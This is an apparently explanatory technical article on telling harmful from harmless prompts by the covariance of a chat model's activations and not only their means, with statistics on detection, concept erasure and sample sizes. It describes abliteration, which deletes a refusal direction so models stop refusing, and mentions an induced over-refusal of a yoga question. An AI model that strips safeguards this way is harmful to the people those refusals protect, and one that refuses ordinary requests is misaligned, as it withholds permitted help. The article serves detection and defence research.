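# When harmful and harmless prompts differ in activation covariance, not in the mean: detection, erasure and defence

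## What does it mean for a difference to lie in the covariance and not in the mean?

Refusal is when a chat model, a language model trained to hold conversations, declines to help with something harmful. As the model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These differ between harmful and harmless prompts, so developers can use them to detect dangerous requests, and other people can use them to strip refusal out of a model. Many tools for both purposes compare the average activation on harmful prompts with the average on harmless ones. Some defences of freely downloadable models therefore try to shrink or disguise the gap between those averages.

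Two sets of activations can have the same average and still differ. One set may be more widely spread than the other, or two quantities may rise together in one set and move in opposite directions in the other. A covariance matrix records both properties. When the averages match, how well we can tell the sets apart depends on how much their covariances differ.

### Activations, means and covariances

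A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial representation and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from this sum. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

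An activation here is the vector that a model computes at one layer and one token position while processing a prompt. With the layer and position fixed (often at the last token of the prompt), each prompt gives one activation, which is a point in a high-dimensional space. A thousand harmful prompts give a cloud of a thousand points, and a thousand harmless prompts give another cloud.

The individual coordinates of this space have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the model would behave the same if one rotated the residual stream together with all the matrices that interact with it. Researchers therefore work with directions. A direction is a vector w of length one, and the position of an activation x along it is the dot product wᵀx.

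The mean μ of a cloud is its centre, the average of its points. The covariance matrix Σ is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ, and it describes the cloud's shape. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much pairs of coordinates vary together. Σ also gives the variance along any unit direction w, which is wᵀΣw. The mean is a first-order statistic because it averages the coordinates themselves, and the covariance is a second-order statistic because it averages products of two coordinates, each measured from its mean. For activations with 4,096 entries, the mean has 4,096 numbers and the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct ones.

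### The difference in means and the refusal direction

The difference in means, r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless), is an arrow from the centre of the harmless cloud to the centre of the harmful one. Its length is the distance between the two centres.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference in means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each they found one difference-in-means direction that "mediates" refusal, meaning that they could suppress or induce refusal by erasing or adding it. When they erased it from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing a test set of 100 harmful instructions. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits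 of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction changed little else. In the largest model of each family, scores on three common tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by at most 1.5 points, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues called their finding an existence proof, said it might not carry over to larger or proprietary models, and left open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger".

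Later work indicates that a single refusal direction is a good first approximation for many models but an incomplete account for some. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reported cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in all the models it tested. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to requests too vague to answer. The directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means parallel, 0 means at right angles). Yet pushing a model along any one of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and wrongly refusing benign ones. The effect of removing one direction also varies by model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice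 of What the Model Knows* (2026), doing so cut the refusal rate on held-out harmful prompts from 1.000 to zero in a Qwen model and from 0.575 to zero in an OLMo model, but only from 0.900 to 0.475 in a Llama model.

An estimated refusal direction was good enough to use in a tool called abliteration, which deletes the direction from a model's weights so that the model largely stops refusing. Open-weight models are exposed to abliteration because anyone can download and edit their weights. The word combines "ablation" and "obliteration", according to *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

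A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that none of this carries over to open weights, because users can switch off any filter outside the model and nobody can monitor all the copies or recall them. Any remaining protection has to be built into the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how well such protection works against real misuse as a key gap in the evidence.

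One way to build protection into the weights is to target the quantity that abliteration estimates. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retrain a model so that harmful and harmless activations overlap along the difference-in-means direction while the model still refuses. They also note that the estimate is limited because a difference in means discards the covariance.

### Two bell curves with the same centre

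A one-dimensional example shows what the discarded part can hold. With invented numbers, the positions of harmless and harmful prompts along a single direction might both form bell curves centered on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for the harmless prompts and 3 for the harmful ones. The difference in means is 0, so a tool that compares only means detects no difference between the two groups.

A standard measure of a detector is the AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. If the score is the position along the line, the AUC here is exactly 0.5. Harmful prompts are concentrated at the far right, which raises the AUC, but they are equally concentrated at the far left, which lowers it by the same amount.

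Scoring each prompt by its distance from the centre, or equivalently by x², instead of by x raises the AUC to 0.80. About 88 per cent of the harmless prompts lie within 1.57 of the centre, against 40 per cent of the harmful ones. For two bell curves with a common centre, this AUC equals (2/π) · arctan(k), where k is the ratio of the wider standard deviation to the narrower. Equal widths give 0.5, a ratio of 2 gives 0.70, and a ratio of 10 gives 0.94.

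In more dimensions, the classes can also differ in how coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, but their correlation is +0.8 for harmful prompts and −0.8 for harmless ones. Each coordinate on its own has the same bell curve in both classes. Along the diagonal where the coordinates rise together, however, the variance is 1.8 for harmful prompts and 0.2 for harmless ones. The standard deviations differ by a factor of 3, so the distance from the centre along the diagonal again gives an AUC of 0.80. Whenever two covariance matrices differ, the variance must differ along at least one direction, because the variances along all directions together determine the matrix. Quadratic discriminant analysis, a classical method, combines such differences across the whole space.

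All of this is arithmetic about bell curves. Only measurement can show whether real models' activations for harmful and harmless prompts have the same centre and different widths, and how much the widths differ.

### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

"The two classes no longer differ" can mean at least three things, and a defence that achieves the weakest may achieve neither of the others.

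In the weakest sense, the means agree along one estimated direction w, so wᵀμ(harmful) = wᵀμ(harmless). They may still lie far apart along some other direction. The estimate of w also depends on the prompts, the layer and the token position, so a direction that shows no gap on one set of prompts may show one on another.

Two classes can have low measured separability along a single direction even when an ordinary linear classifier can easily tell them apart by their means. Brugere and colleagues measure separability as the squared gap between the two means along the difference-in-means direction, divided by the sum of the two variances along it. If the direction is computed from the true means, a gap of exactly zero implies that the means are equal in every coordinate, because their whole difference lies along that direction. But the ratio can also be small because the variances are large.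 Suppose the means differ by 1 in a coordinate with variance 25 and by 0.3 in an independent coordinate with variance 0.01, with the same variances in both classes. The ratio along the difference in means is only 0.024, which for normal distributions corresponds to an AUC of 0.56, barely above chance. In the second coordinate alone, the means are three standard deviations apart and the AUC is 0.98.

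A stronger condition is that the means agree in every direction, so that r is the zero vector. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on concept erasure (changing a representation so that a chosen class of predictors can no longer recover a given label from it), proved that equal class means are equivalent to linear guardedness. Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor of the label achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function. Convex losses include squared error and the cross-entropy that most classifiers minimise.

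If the class means are equal, no linear predictor has a lower expected convex loss than the best constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every point with its class mean cannot increase a linear predictor's expected loss. When the means are equal, this replacement makes all the points identical, so the predictor gives the same output for each and can do no better than a constant guess. Conversely, if a constant guess is optimal among linear predictors under cross-entropy, the class means must be equal.

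With two classes, erasing a single direction is enough to reach this state, because the difference between the two class means is one vector. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains this link between difference-in-means directions and linear erasure.

Both pairs of classes in the previous part satisfy linear guardedness, yet distance from the centre still separates them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can be informative, as measured by AUC, when the class means are equal. Suppose that every harmless prompt scores 0, nine harmful prompts in ten score 1, and the tenth scores −9. Both means are 0, but a random harmful prompt outranks a random harmless one nine times in ten, so the AUC is 0.9. The theorem concerns average loss, where one large error can offset nine small successes, whereas AUC depends only on how the scores rank. If the scores in both classes follow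 symmetric bell curves, equal means do give an AUC of 0.5, but real activations need not be symmetric.

The strongest of the three conditions is that the classes have the same mean and the same covariance. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extended the theorem on linear predictors to polynomials. If both statistics match, no quadratic predictor achieves a lower convex loss than a constant guess. For cross-entropy loss, the converse also holds. *Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries* (2022) gives the matching result for kernel methods, which are linear in a large set of non-linear features. A method with a quadratic kernel cannot predict the label when the means and covariances are identical.

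Two classes with equal means and covariances can still differ. A variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1, as does a standard normal variable, but a value of 0.37 could only have come from the normal one. No predictor can tell the classes apart only when their distributions are identical. If both classes were exactly normal, equal means and covariances would make them identical, since a normal distribution has no other parameters.

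When a difference lies in the covariance and not in the mean, the two groups' means are equal in every direction but their covariances differ. If harmful and harmless prompts differ in this way, one can ask whether a detector finds the difference with a realistic number of examples, whether anyone can erase it without ruining the model, and whether detecting or erasing it affects refusals. Refusals might not change, because being able to read a property from activations does not guarantee being able to control the behaviour that goes with it. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, a probe (a small classifier that takes activations as its input) kept an accuracy of 1.0 in all three models after the refusal direction was removed, including the two that had stopped refusing altogether.

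## How well can two classes with equal means be told apart?

The best possible detector divides the probability density of an activation x among harmful prompts by its density among harmless ones, and labels the prompt harmful when the ratio is high enough. With the right threshold, no other rule makes fewer errors. Nobody knows these densities for a real language model, but if both classes are normally distributed, their means and covariances determine the densities, and we can derive the best rule algebraically.

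### The likelihood ratio of two normal classes

Let μ_U and Σ_U be the mean and covariance of activations on harmful (unsafe) prompts, and μ_S and Σ_S those on harmless (safe) prompts. Apart from a constant that both classes share, the log density of a normal class is −½ log|Σ| − ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. Subtracting the harmless log density from the harmful one gives the log-likelihood ratio:

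L(x) = ½(x − μ_S)ᵀΣ_S⁻¹(x − μ_S) − ½(x − μ_U)ᵀΣ_U⁻¹(x − μ_U) − ½ log(|Σ_U| / |Σ_S|)

If half of all prompts are harmful, the best rule labels x harmful when L(x) is above 0. If harmful prompts are rarer, the threshold rises to the logarithm of the odds that a prompt is harmless.

Suppose first that the covariances are equal, so Σ_U = Σ_S = Σ. Both quadratic terms then contain the same ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which cancels, and what remains is linear in x:

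L(x) = (μ_U − μ_S)ᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant

This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which goes back to Ronald Fisher's work in 1936. It scores an activation along the direction Σ⁻¹(μ_U − μ_S), the difference in means adjusted for the spread within each class. If the means are equal too, this direction is the zero vector and every prompt gets the same score.

Now suppose that the means are equal and the covariances differ. With x measured from the shared mean, the linear terms vanish:

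L(x) = ½xᵀ(Σ_S⁻¹ − Σ_U⁻¹)x − ½ log(|Σ_U| / |Σ_S|)

This is quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) for classes with equal means. When both the means and the covariances differ, the QDA score has linear and quadratic terms.

The quadratic part is a weighted sum of products of pairs of coordinates, so a linear classifier could compute it if given every such product as an extra input. A kernel method avoids writing out the products by using a similarity between each pair of activations, such as their squared dot product.

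For the previous section's pair of coordinates, with correlations of +0.8 and −0.8, the score is 4.44 times the product x₁x₂. The best rule is to call a prompt harmful when the two coordinates have the same sign, which is right 80 per cent of the time.

### One contribution per direction

With thousands of coordinates, the matrix Σ_S⁻¹ − Σ_U⁻¹ is hard to interpret directly, but a change of coordinates splits the score into separate contributions. The first step is whitening with the harmless covariance, which rescales the space so that the harmless cloud has variance 1 in every direction. The harmful cloud generally remains an ellipsoid with perpendicular axes. Its variances along those axes are the generalised eigenvalues λ of the two covariance matrices, the solutions of Σ_U f = λΣ_S f.

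Let z be a prompt's position along one of these axes. Its variance is 1 for harmless prompts and λ for harmful ones. Within each class the positions along different axes are uncorrelated, and so independent if the class is normal. The log-likelihood ratio is then a sum over the axes:

L(x) = Σ [½(1 − 1/λ)z² − ½ log λ]

A direction with λ = 1 contributes nothing, because the two classes have the same spread along it. A position far from the centre is evidence of harm when λ is above 1, and a position near the centre is evidence of harm when λ is below 1. The signal therefore lies in directions with unusually large or small λ. The correlated pair has one of each, with λ = 9 along the diagonal where the coordinates rise together and λ = 1/9 at right angles to it.

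Okamoto (1961), in *Discrimination for Variance Matrices*, derived this form and proved that the expected loss of the best rule falls strictly as any λ moves away from 1 in either direction. Okamoto also showed that if only a fixed number of directions can be kept, the best choice takes some from the top of the list of eigenvalues and the rest from the bottom. Separation depends on all the eigenvalues, which makes the theory more complicated than LDA, where the classes have equal covariances and separation depends only on the Mahalanobis distance between the means.

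### Variance 1 against variance 9

The two bell curves of the previous section, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, correspond to a single direction with λ = 9. The log-likelihood ratio is (4/9)z² − 1.10, which is positive, favouring the wider class, when |z| is above 1.57. When the classes are equally common, this cutoff classifies 74 per cent of prompts correctly.

A single threshold on z does worse, but better than chance. Labelling a prompt harmful when z is above 1.57 finds 30 per cent of the harmful prompts and mislabels 6 per cent of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 62 per cent. The AUC of z is still 0.5 because it combines all thresholds, and some do worse than chance, such as −1.57, where accuracy is only 38 per cent. Linear guardedness also allows 62 per cent accuracy, because it concerns convex losses and the error rate is not convex.

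The 74 per cent rule misses 40 per cent of harmful prompts and flags 12 per cent of harmless ones. Moving the cutoff to |z| = 1.08 makes both error rates 28 per cent but slightly raises the average. Okamoto pointed out that when equally common classes differ only in their means, the cutoff with the lowest average error also makes the two error rates equal, so there is no need to choose between these goals.

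The AUC does not take into account how common harmful prompts are, which also affects how well they can be detected. If only 1 prompt in 100 is harmful, the cutoff with the fewest errors rises to |z| = 3.58, which still catches 23 per cent of harmful prompts and flags only about 1 in 2,900 harmless ones. If harmful prompts instead have the narrower curve, with λ = 1/9, the best score still has an AUC of 0.80. But even at the centre, the harmful density is only three times the harmless one, which cannot outweigh odds of 99 to 1, so the rule with the fewest errors labels every prompt harmless. Evidence that an individual prompt is harmful can be very strong along a direction in which harmful prompts spread unusually widely, but it is limited along one in which they cluster tightly.

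Combining several directions can make the classes easier to tell apart. When the classes are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is half the integral of the smaller of the two densities. The smaller density is never more than the square root of their product, so this error rate is at most ½∫√(p_S p_U), the Bhattacharyya bound. Zhang and Sim (2007), in *Discriminant subspace analysis*, preferred this bound to Fisher's measure of separation because Fisher's has no general relation to the lowest achievable error. If the directions are independent, the integral is a product of one factor per direction. For normal classes with equal means, each factor is (4λ/(1 + λ)²)^(1/4), where λ is the ratio of the two variances in that direction. This factor is √0.6 when λ is 9, so with k such directions the lowest possible error rate is at most ½(0.6)^(k/2).

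| Independent directions with λ = 9 | Upper bound on the error | Actual error of the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.7% | 25.8% |
| 2 | 30.0% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 13.9% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 1.0% |

Combining ten directions, each a mediocre detector alone, gives an error of about 1 per cent. By the same bound, they separate the classes as well as a gap in means of 4.5 standard deviations would if the covariances were equal.

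Much weaker differences can also add up in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in which harmful prompts have just 10 per cent more variance (λ = 1.1) is nearly useless on its own, and about 450 such directions lower the bound as much as one with λ = 9. But if all 4,096 directions of an activation had λ = 1.1, the error would be at most 4.9 per cent. This assumes that the detector has the true covariances, and it is very hard to estimate so many small differences from a limited set of prompts.

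### A small gap in means can still separate the classes

Before turning to covariance, an investigator should check that the means agree. As the previous section showed, two classes can be poorly separated along the difference in means but well separated along another direction.

Suppose the classes have the same covariance and their means differ by 0.2 on each of two independent axes. The standard deviation is 2 on the first axis and 0.04 on the second. Along the line joining the means, the means are 0.28 apart and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the gap is only 0.2 standard deviations and the AUC is 0.56.

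Whitening changes the picture. Dividing each axis by its standard deviation turns the gaps into 0.1 and 5. The distance between the means in the rescaled space is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √[(μ_U − μ_S)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ_U − μ_S)] = √(0.1² + 5²) ≈ 5.0

For normal classes with equal covariances, the AUC of the best score is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Here the AUC is above 0.999, and the best rule misclassifies 0.6 per cent of prompts. LDA achieves this because it gives the second axis 2,500 times the weight of the first. In effect, it whitens the activations before taking the difference in means.

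A fair test of whether covariance matters therefore compares a quadratic detector with LDA, and credits covariance only with what the quadratic detector adds.

Principal component analysis, a common way to reduce the dimension of data, can discard this kind of signal. It keeps the directions in which the data vary most, so in the example it would keep the first axis and drop the second. Zhang and Sim raised the same concern about Fisherface, a face-recognition method that runs principal component analysis before LDA, because the low-variance directions it discards may contain the information that separates the classes.

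### Twins and the history of equal-mean discrimination

Okamoto wrote that statisticians had extensively studied how to tell classes apart by their means, but had not studied the case where the means are equal and the covariances differ. Okamoto suggested that this was because the theory was complex and applications were scarce, and then gave the example of telling identical twins from fraternal ones.

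If we subtract one twin's measurements from the other's, the average difference is zero for both identical and fraternal twins, because which twin comes first is arbitrary. Identical twins resemble each other more, so their differences have a smaller variance, and we can use this variance, but not the mean, to tell the two kinds of twins apart.

Okamoto analysed ten body measurements, such as height and head breadth, from 143 same-sex pairs of twin schoolchildren in Osaka, 91 identical and 52 fraternal. The three largest generalised eigenvalues were 19.6, 9.0 and 5.4. If these estimates were exactly right, a rule that used only the first direction and equalised the two error rates would misclassify 22 per cent of pairs. Adding the second direction would cut this to 14 per cent. Okamoto also corrected for error in estimating the first eigenvalue and its direction, which raised the expected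 error on identical twins from 22 to 27 per cent.

Maurice Bartlett and N. W. Please also used ten measurements on twins in their 1963 paper *Discrimination in the case of zero mean differences*, with 15 pairs of each kind for each sex. To avoid estimating two full covariance matrices, they assumed that within a class all measurements have the same variance and all pairs of measurements have the same correlation. The quadratic score then depends only on the sum of the squared differences and the square of the sum of the differences.

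Bartlett and Please intended their cutoff to make the two error rates equal, but Musket (1971) showed in *An Evaluation of Kendall's Order-statistic method of Discriminant Analysis and Related Studies* that it does not. They had estimated that the differences between fraternal twins had 3.8 times the variance of those between identical twins among females, and 2.2 times among males. For the females, the model implies error rates of 5.4 and 9.6 per cent with the original cutoff, and 7.7 per cent for both with a corrected one. The original cutoff, where the two likelihoods are equal, gives a slightly lower average error of 7.5 per cent.

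On the actual twins, Bartlett and Please reported error rates of 13 and 0 per cent for the two groups of females, but 47 and 27 per cent for the males. With 15 pairs in each group, the males account for 11 mistakes in 30, about twice as many as the fitted model implies. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, so the assumption of a single variance and a single correlation may have fitted the male twins poorly.

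M. M. Desu and Seymour Geisser, who had given a Bayesian treatment of the equal-mean problem, published *Methods and Applications of Equal-Mean Discrimination* in 1972. Peter Lachenbruch's 1975 paper *Zero mean difference discrimination and the absolute linear discriminant function* applied a linear rule to the absolute values of the measurements. This is a compromise between LDA and QDA because the absolute values let the rule detect a difference in spread with only one weight for each measurement.

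When two groups have equal true means, ordinary LDA fitted to data still returns a direction, because the sample means almost never coincide exactly. Schwemer and Mickey (1980), in *A note on the linear discriminant function when group means are equal*, derived LDA's error rates in this setting when one covariance matrix is a known multiple of the other. They offered the results as a check on simulation programs.

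### Finding the directions of unequal variance

Other researchers looked for the informative directions before choosing a classifier. Their methods come from different fields but require nearly the same calculation when the two classes have equal means.

The Fukunaga-Koontz transform, from pattern recognition, adds the two classes' second-moment matrices and whitens the sum. These matrices are the covariances if the data are measured from the shared mean. After the transform, the two matrices add up to the identity matrix. Zhang and Sim explain that they therefore have the same eigenvectors, and that the two eigenvalues for each eigenvector add up to 1. The direction with the most variance in one class therefore has the least in the other. A direction with variances of 1 and 9 gets eigenvalues of 0.1 and 0.9, whose ratio is λ. Zhang and Sim also cite a proof that, under certain conditions,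 the transform is the best linear approximation to a quadratic classifier.

This transform alone is not designed to distinguish a difference in means from a difference in spread. In *On Extensions to Fisher's Linear Discriminant Function*, Longstaff (1987) combined it with Fisher's method so that the selected directions could reflect both.

Statisticians reached a similar method through regression. Sufficient dimension reduction looks for a small set of directions that keeps all the information the data hold about an outcome. An early method, sliced inverse regression, groups the data by outcome and compares the group means. *A New Covariance Estimator for Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2019) notes that sliced inverse regression cannot recover any of the relevant directions when the outcome depends on them symmetrically about zero. The twin problem has this symmetry, since a height difference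 of +3 centimetres is as informative as one of −3.

Cook and Weisberg proposed sliced average variance estimation in 1991. *Asymptotics for sliced average variance estimation* (2007) explains that it estimates how the variance of the data depends on the outcome, whereas an older method estimates how the mean does. It whitens the data with their overall covariance and looks for directions in which the variance within a class is far from 1. With two equally large classes and λ = 9, the variances after whitening are 1.8 and 0.2. When the class means are equal, the method finds the same directions as the Fukunaga-Koontz transform. It can also detect a difference in means, because such a difference makes the variance within each class smaller than the overall variance.

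Common spatial patterns, a method for analysing brain recordings, uses the same idea. Electrodes on the scalp record voltages that oscillate around zero, so the average voltage is little help in telling whether a person is imagining moving the left or the right hand. The strength of the oscillations, measured by their variance, differs between the two tasks. The method finds weighted combinations of electrodes whose variance is high during one task and low during the other.

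The analogy with language models is limited by the amount of data per example. A recording of a few seconds contains hundreds of measurements, enough to estimate the variance along a direction from one trial. A prompt read at one layer and one token position gives only one activation, and so one value of z per direction. A detector for individual prompts therefore has to combine many directions or read many token positions to be accurate.

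Two more recent papers, *Sparse quadratic classification rules via linear dimension reduction* (2017) and *Precision Matrix Regularization in Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Improved Quadratic Discriminant Classification* (2025), reduce the number of dimensions and then apply QDA in the smaller space. They do this because full QDA needs the inverse of each class's covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate when there are many dimensions.

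### When the data are not normal

The QDA score is the best possible score only if both classes are normally distributed. Otherwise, it can fail badly even with the exact means and covariances.

Suppose that every harmless prompt has a position z of +1 or −1 along some direction, with equal probability. Among harmful prompts, 91 per cent sit at exactly 0, and the other 9 per cent are split evenly between +10 and −10. Both means are 0 and the variances are 1 and 9, as in the example with bell curves, so the QDA rule still labels a prompt harmful when |z| is above 1.57. It correctly labels only 9 per cent of the harmful prompts. Ranking prompts by z² gives an AUC of 0.09, much worse than chance, because most harmful prompts lie closer to the centre than any harmless one. Yet the classes do not overlap, and a rule that checked whether |z| equals 1 would classify every prompt correctly.

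The average of a quadratic score depends only on the mean and covariance, whatever the shape of the distribution. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, harmful prompts add ½(λ − 1)²/λ more to the QDA score on average than harmless ones, and this gap is positive unless λ = 1. A difference in covariance therefore always shows up in the average score over many prompts. But a few extreme prompts can produce that difference in averages, as they do here, and leave the score useless for judging individual prompts.

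Extreme values also distort the estimates, since a covariance matrix averages squared deviations and one outlier can dominate it. A small sample may not reveal that the data are prone to outliers. Musket tested classifiers on data from the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance does not exist, and from the uniform distribution, which has no tails, because both are difficult to distinguish from a normal distribution in a small sample. In a further test on skewed (lognormal) data with a small gap in means, LDA did clearly worse than a simple method that sets cutoffs on one variable at a time, but the two did about equally well when the gap was larger.

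Linear rules can tolerate non-normal data fairly well in other cases. In *Robustness to nonnormality of the linear discriminant function*, Balakrishnan and Kocherlakota compared LDA with the true likelihood ratio on mixtures of normal distributions. The likelihood ratio had a lower error rate every time, but they judged LDA to be quite robust and did not think the difference was large enough to recommend switching. LDA does not use differences in spread, so their finding is little evidence that QDA is also robust.

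A later twin study suggests that squares are not always the best choice on real data. Reed, Norton and Christian (1977), in *Sources of information for discriminating MZ and DZ twins by dermatoglyphic patterns*, measured 45 features of the skin ridges on the fingers, palms and soles of 360 same-sex pairs. Identical and fraternal twins generally had the same means. A linear function of the absolute differences within each pair classified 87.5 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 62 per cent for calling every pair identical. Functions of the squared differences were less accurate. Reed and colleagues did not explain why, but squaring gives large differences more influence, which is a disadvantage when the data contain outliers. They appear to have tested the function on the same pairs they used to fit it, so 87.5 per cent is probably somewhat too high.

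These results are a reason to try several scores on activations, including absolute values, kernel methods and the QDA formula. Cutoffs and error rates should come from prompts not used in fitting, because the bell-curve formulas can give figures that are too high or too low.

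## How many examples does it take to find a difference in covariance?

The error rates in the previous section assume the detector uses the true means and covariances. In practice it uses estimates from a few hundred prompts. Brugere and colleagues, for example, estimated refusal directions from 300 prompts per class and used 864 per class to measure separability in a small Llama model whose activations have 2,048 entries.

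A covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has 8,390,656 distinct entries, but 300 activations contain only about 1.2 million numbers. Once we subtract their mean, the activations span at most 299 dimensions, so their sample covariance matrix has rank at most 299. The sample variance is zero in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 3,797, so the matrix doesn't have the inverse that QDA needs.

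Finding the direction along which the variances differ takes more prompts than measuring the difference once the direction is known. For normally distributed data, 300 prompts give the variance along a direction chosen in advance to within about 8 per cent, regardless of the number of dimensions, d. About 1,800 prompts per class are enough to distinguish a variance ratio of 1.1 from 1 at two standard errors. If the direction is unknown, the number of prompts needed depends on d.

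### Estimating a difference in means

The simplest case is isotropic noise, where activations within each class vary independently with variance 1 in every direction. Let δ be the true difference in means and n the number of prompts per class. Each coordinate of the estimated difference has an error with variance 2/n, because each class contributes 1/n. Over d coordinates, the error has a squared length of about 2d/n. In high dimensions it is also nearly perpendicular to δ, so by Pythagoras the squared cosine between the estimated and true differences is about

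‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + 2d/n)

With means five standard deviations apart, 4,096 dimensions and 300 prompts per class, this is 25/(25 + 27.3) = 0.48. With 10,000 prompts per class it is 0.97.

Even when the means are equal, the error term gives the estimated difference a length of about √27.3 = 5.2. On the 300 prompts per class used to compute it, two identical classes would seem to be 5.2 standard deviations apart, with an AUC above 0.999, but on new prompts the AUC would be 0.5. Brugere and colleagues note that when an activation has more dimensions than a batch has prompts, some direction separates the batch perfectly. One variant of their method therefore compares each layer's separability with its separability under 50 random shuffles of the labels.

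### The eigenvalue threshold

To look for an unknown direction of unusual variance, one can whiten the activations with the harmless covariance and take the leading eigenvector of the harmful covariance. Suppose the whitening is perfect, and harmful prompts have variance λ along one direction and 1 along all others. Statisticians call this a spiked covariance model.

Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, worked out when such a direction affects the sample eigenvalues. As d and n grow in a fixed ratio, the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the rest only if

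λ > 1 + √(d/n)

Below this threshold, the largest eigenvalue approaches (1 + √(d/n))², the same value it would approach if no direction were special. The threshold is 2.54 for 2,048 dimensions and 864 prompts, and 4.70 for 4,096 dimensions and 300 prompts.

The threshold exists because sampling error alone spreads the eigenvalues out. With 300 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the non-zero sample eigenvalues range from about 7 to 22 even if every true variance is 1, so a direction with a true variance of 3 does not stand out from them. Above the threshold, a direction with true variance λ has a sample eigenvalue of λ + (d/n)λ/(λ − 1), which overstates the true variance. In a simulation with 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 samples, Baik and Silverstein observed 4.59 for a direction with a true variance of 4, where the formula gives 4.67. The result does not require normal data, and it also matched simulations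 with variables that were always +1 or −1.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché found the transition earlier for complex-valued normal data, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) notes that the threshold disappears as d/n goes to 0. Any fixed λ above 1 therefore becomes visible with enough prompts, but λ = 2 takes more than d prompts and λ = 1.1 takes more than 100d, or 409,600 in 4,096 dimensions.

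Even above the threshold, the leading eigenvector is only partly aligned with the true direction. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives the limiting squared cosine between them as (ω² − c)/(ω² + cω), where ω = λ − 1 and c = d/n. The table compares this alignment with that of an estimated mean difference, assuming isotropic noise throughout.

| Dimensions | Prompts per class | Smallest visible λ | Squared cosine, direction with λ = 9 | Squared cosine, means 5 standard deviations apart |
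|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 300 | 3.61 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 2,048 | 864 | 2.54 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 4,096 | 300 | 4.70 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 4,096 | 864 | 3.18 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 1.64 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

An inaccurate direction makes a worse detector. Along the true direction, the harmful variance is λ = 9 and the AUC is 0.80. Along an estimated direction whose squared cosine with the true one is 0.29, the harmful variance is only 1 + 0.29 × 8 = 3.3, and the AUC falls to 0.68.

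Directions along which harmful prompts cluster unusually tightly are harder to find. If n is larger than d, such a direction produces an unusually small sample eigenvalue when λ is below 1 − √(d/n). If d is larger than n, Baik and Silverstein proved that it has no effect on the limiting sample eigenvalues. Okamoto's best choice of directions includes some from each end of the list of eigenvalues, but those at the lower end can't be detected when d is larger than n.

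Detecting that some direction has unusual variance is easier than identifying the direction. *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data* (2013) studies tests of whether all directions have the same variance. Below the threshold, these tests can still do better than chance, but their power does not approach 100 per cent as d and n grow together.

### Real activations are not isotropic

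Real activations vary much more along some directions than along others, so estimating the difference in means can take far fewer examples than the isotropic formula suggests. In an undefended Llama model, Brugere and colleagues compared refusal directions estimated from separate sets of 300 prompts per class and found an average cosine of 0.99. Under isotropic noise, the expected cosine between two independent estimates is again ‖δ‖²/(‖δ‖² + 2d/n). At one of the middle layers, the means were 5.4 standard deviations apart along the estimated direction, so isotropic noise in 2,048 dimensions would give a cosine of only 0.68. A cosine of 0.99 would require total noise about as small as that of 45 isotropic dimensions.

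After Brugere and colleagues trained the model to hide the difference in means, the average cosine was about 0.8 and varied widely. The estimated difference in the middle layers also shrank from 2.37 to 0.22, so noise made up a larger share of the estimate.

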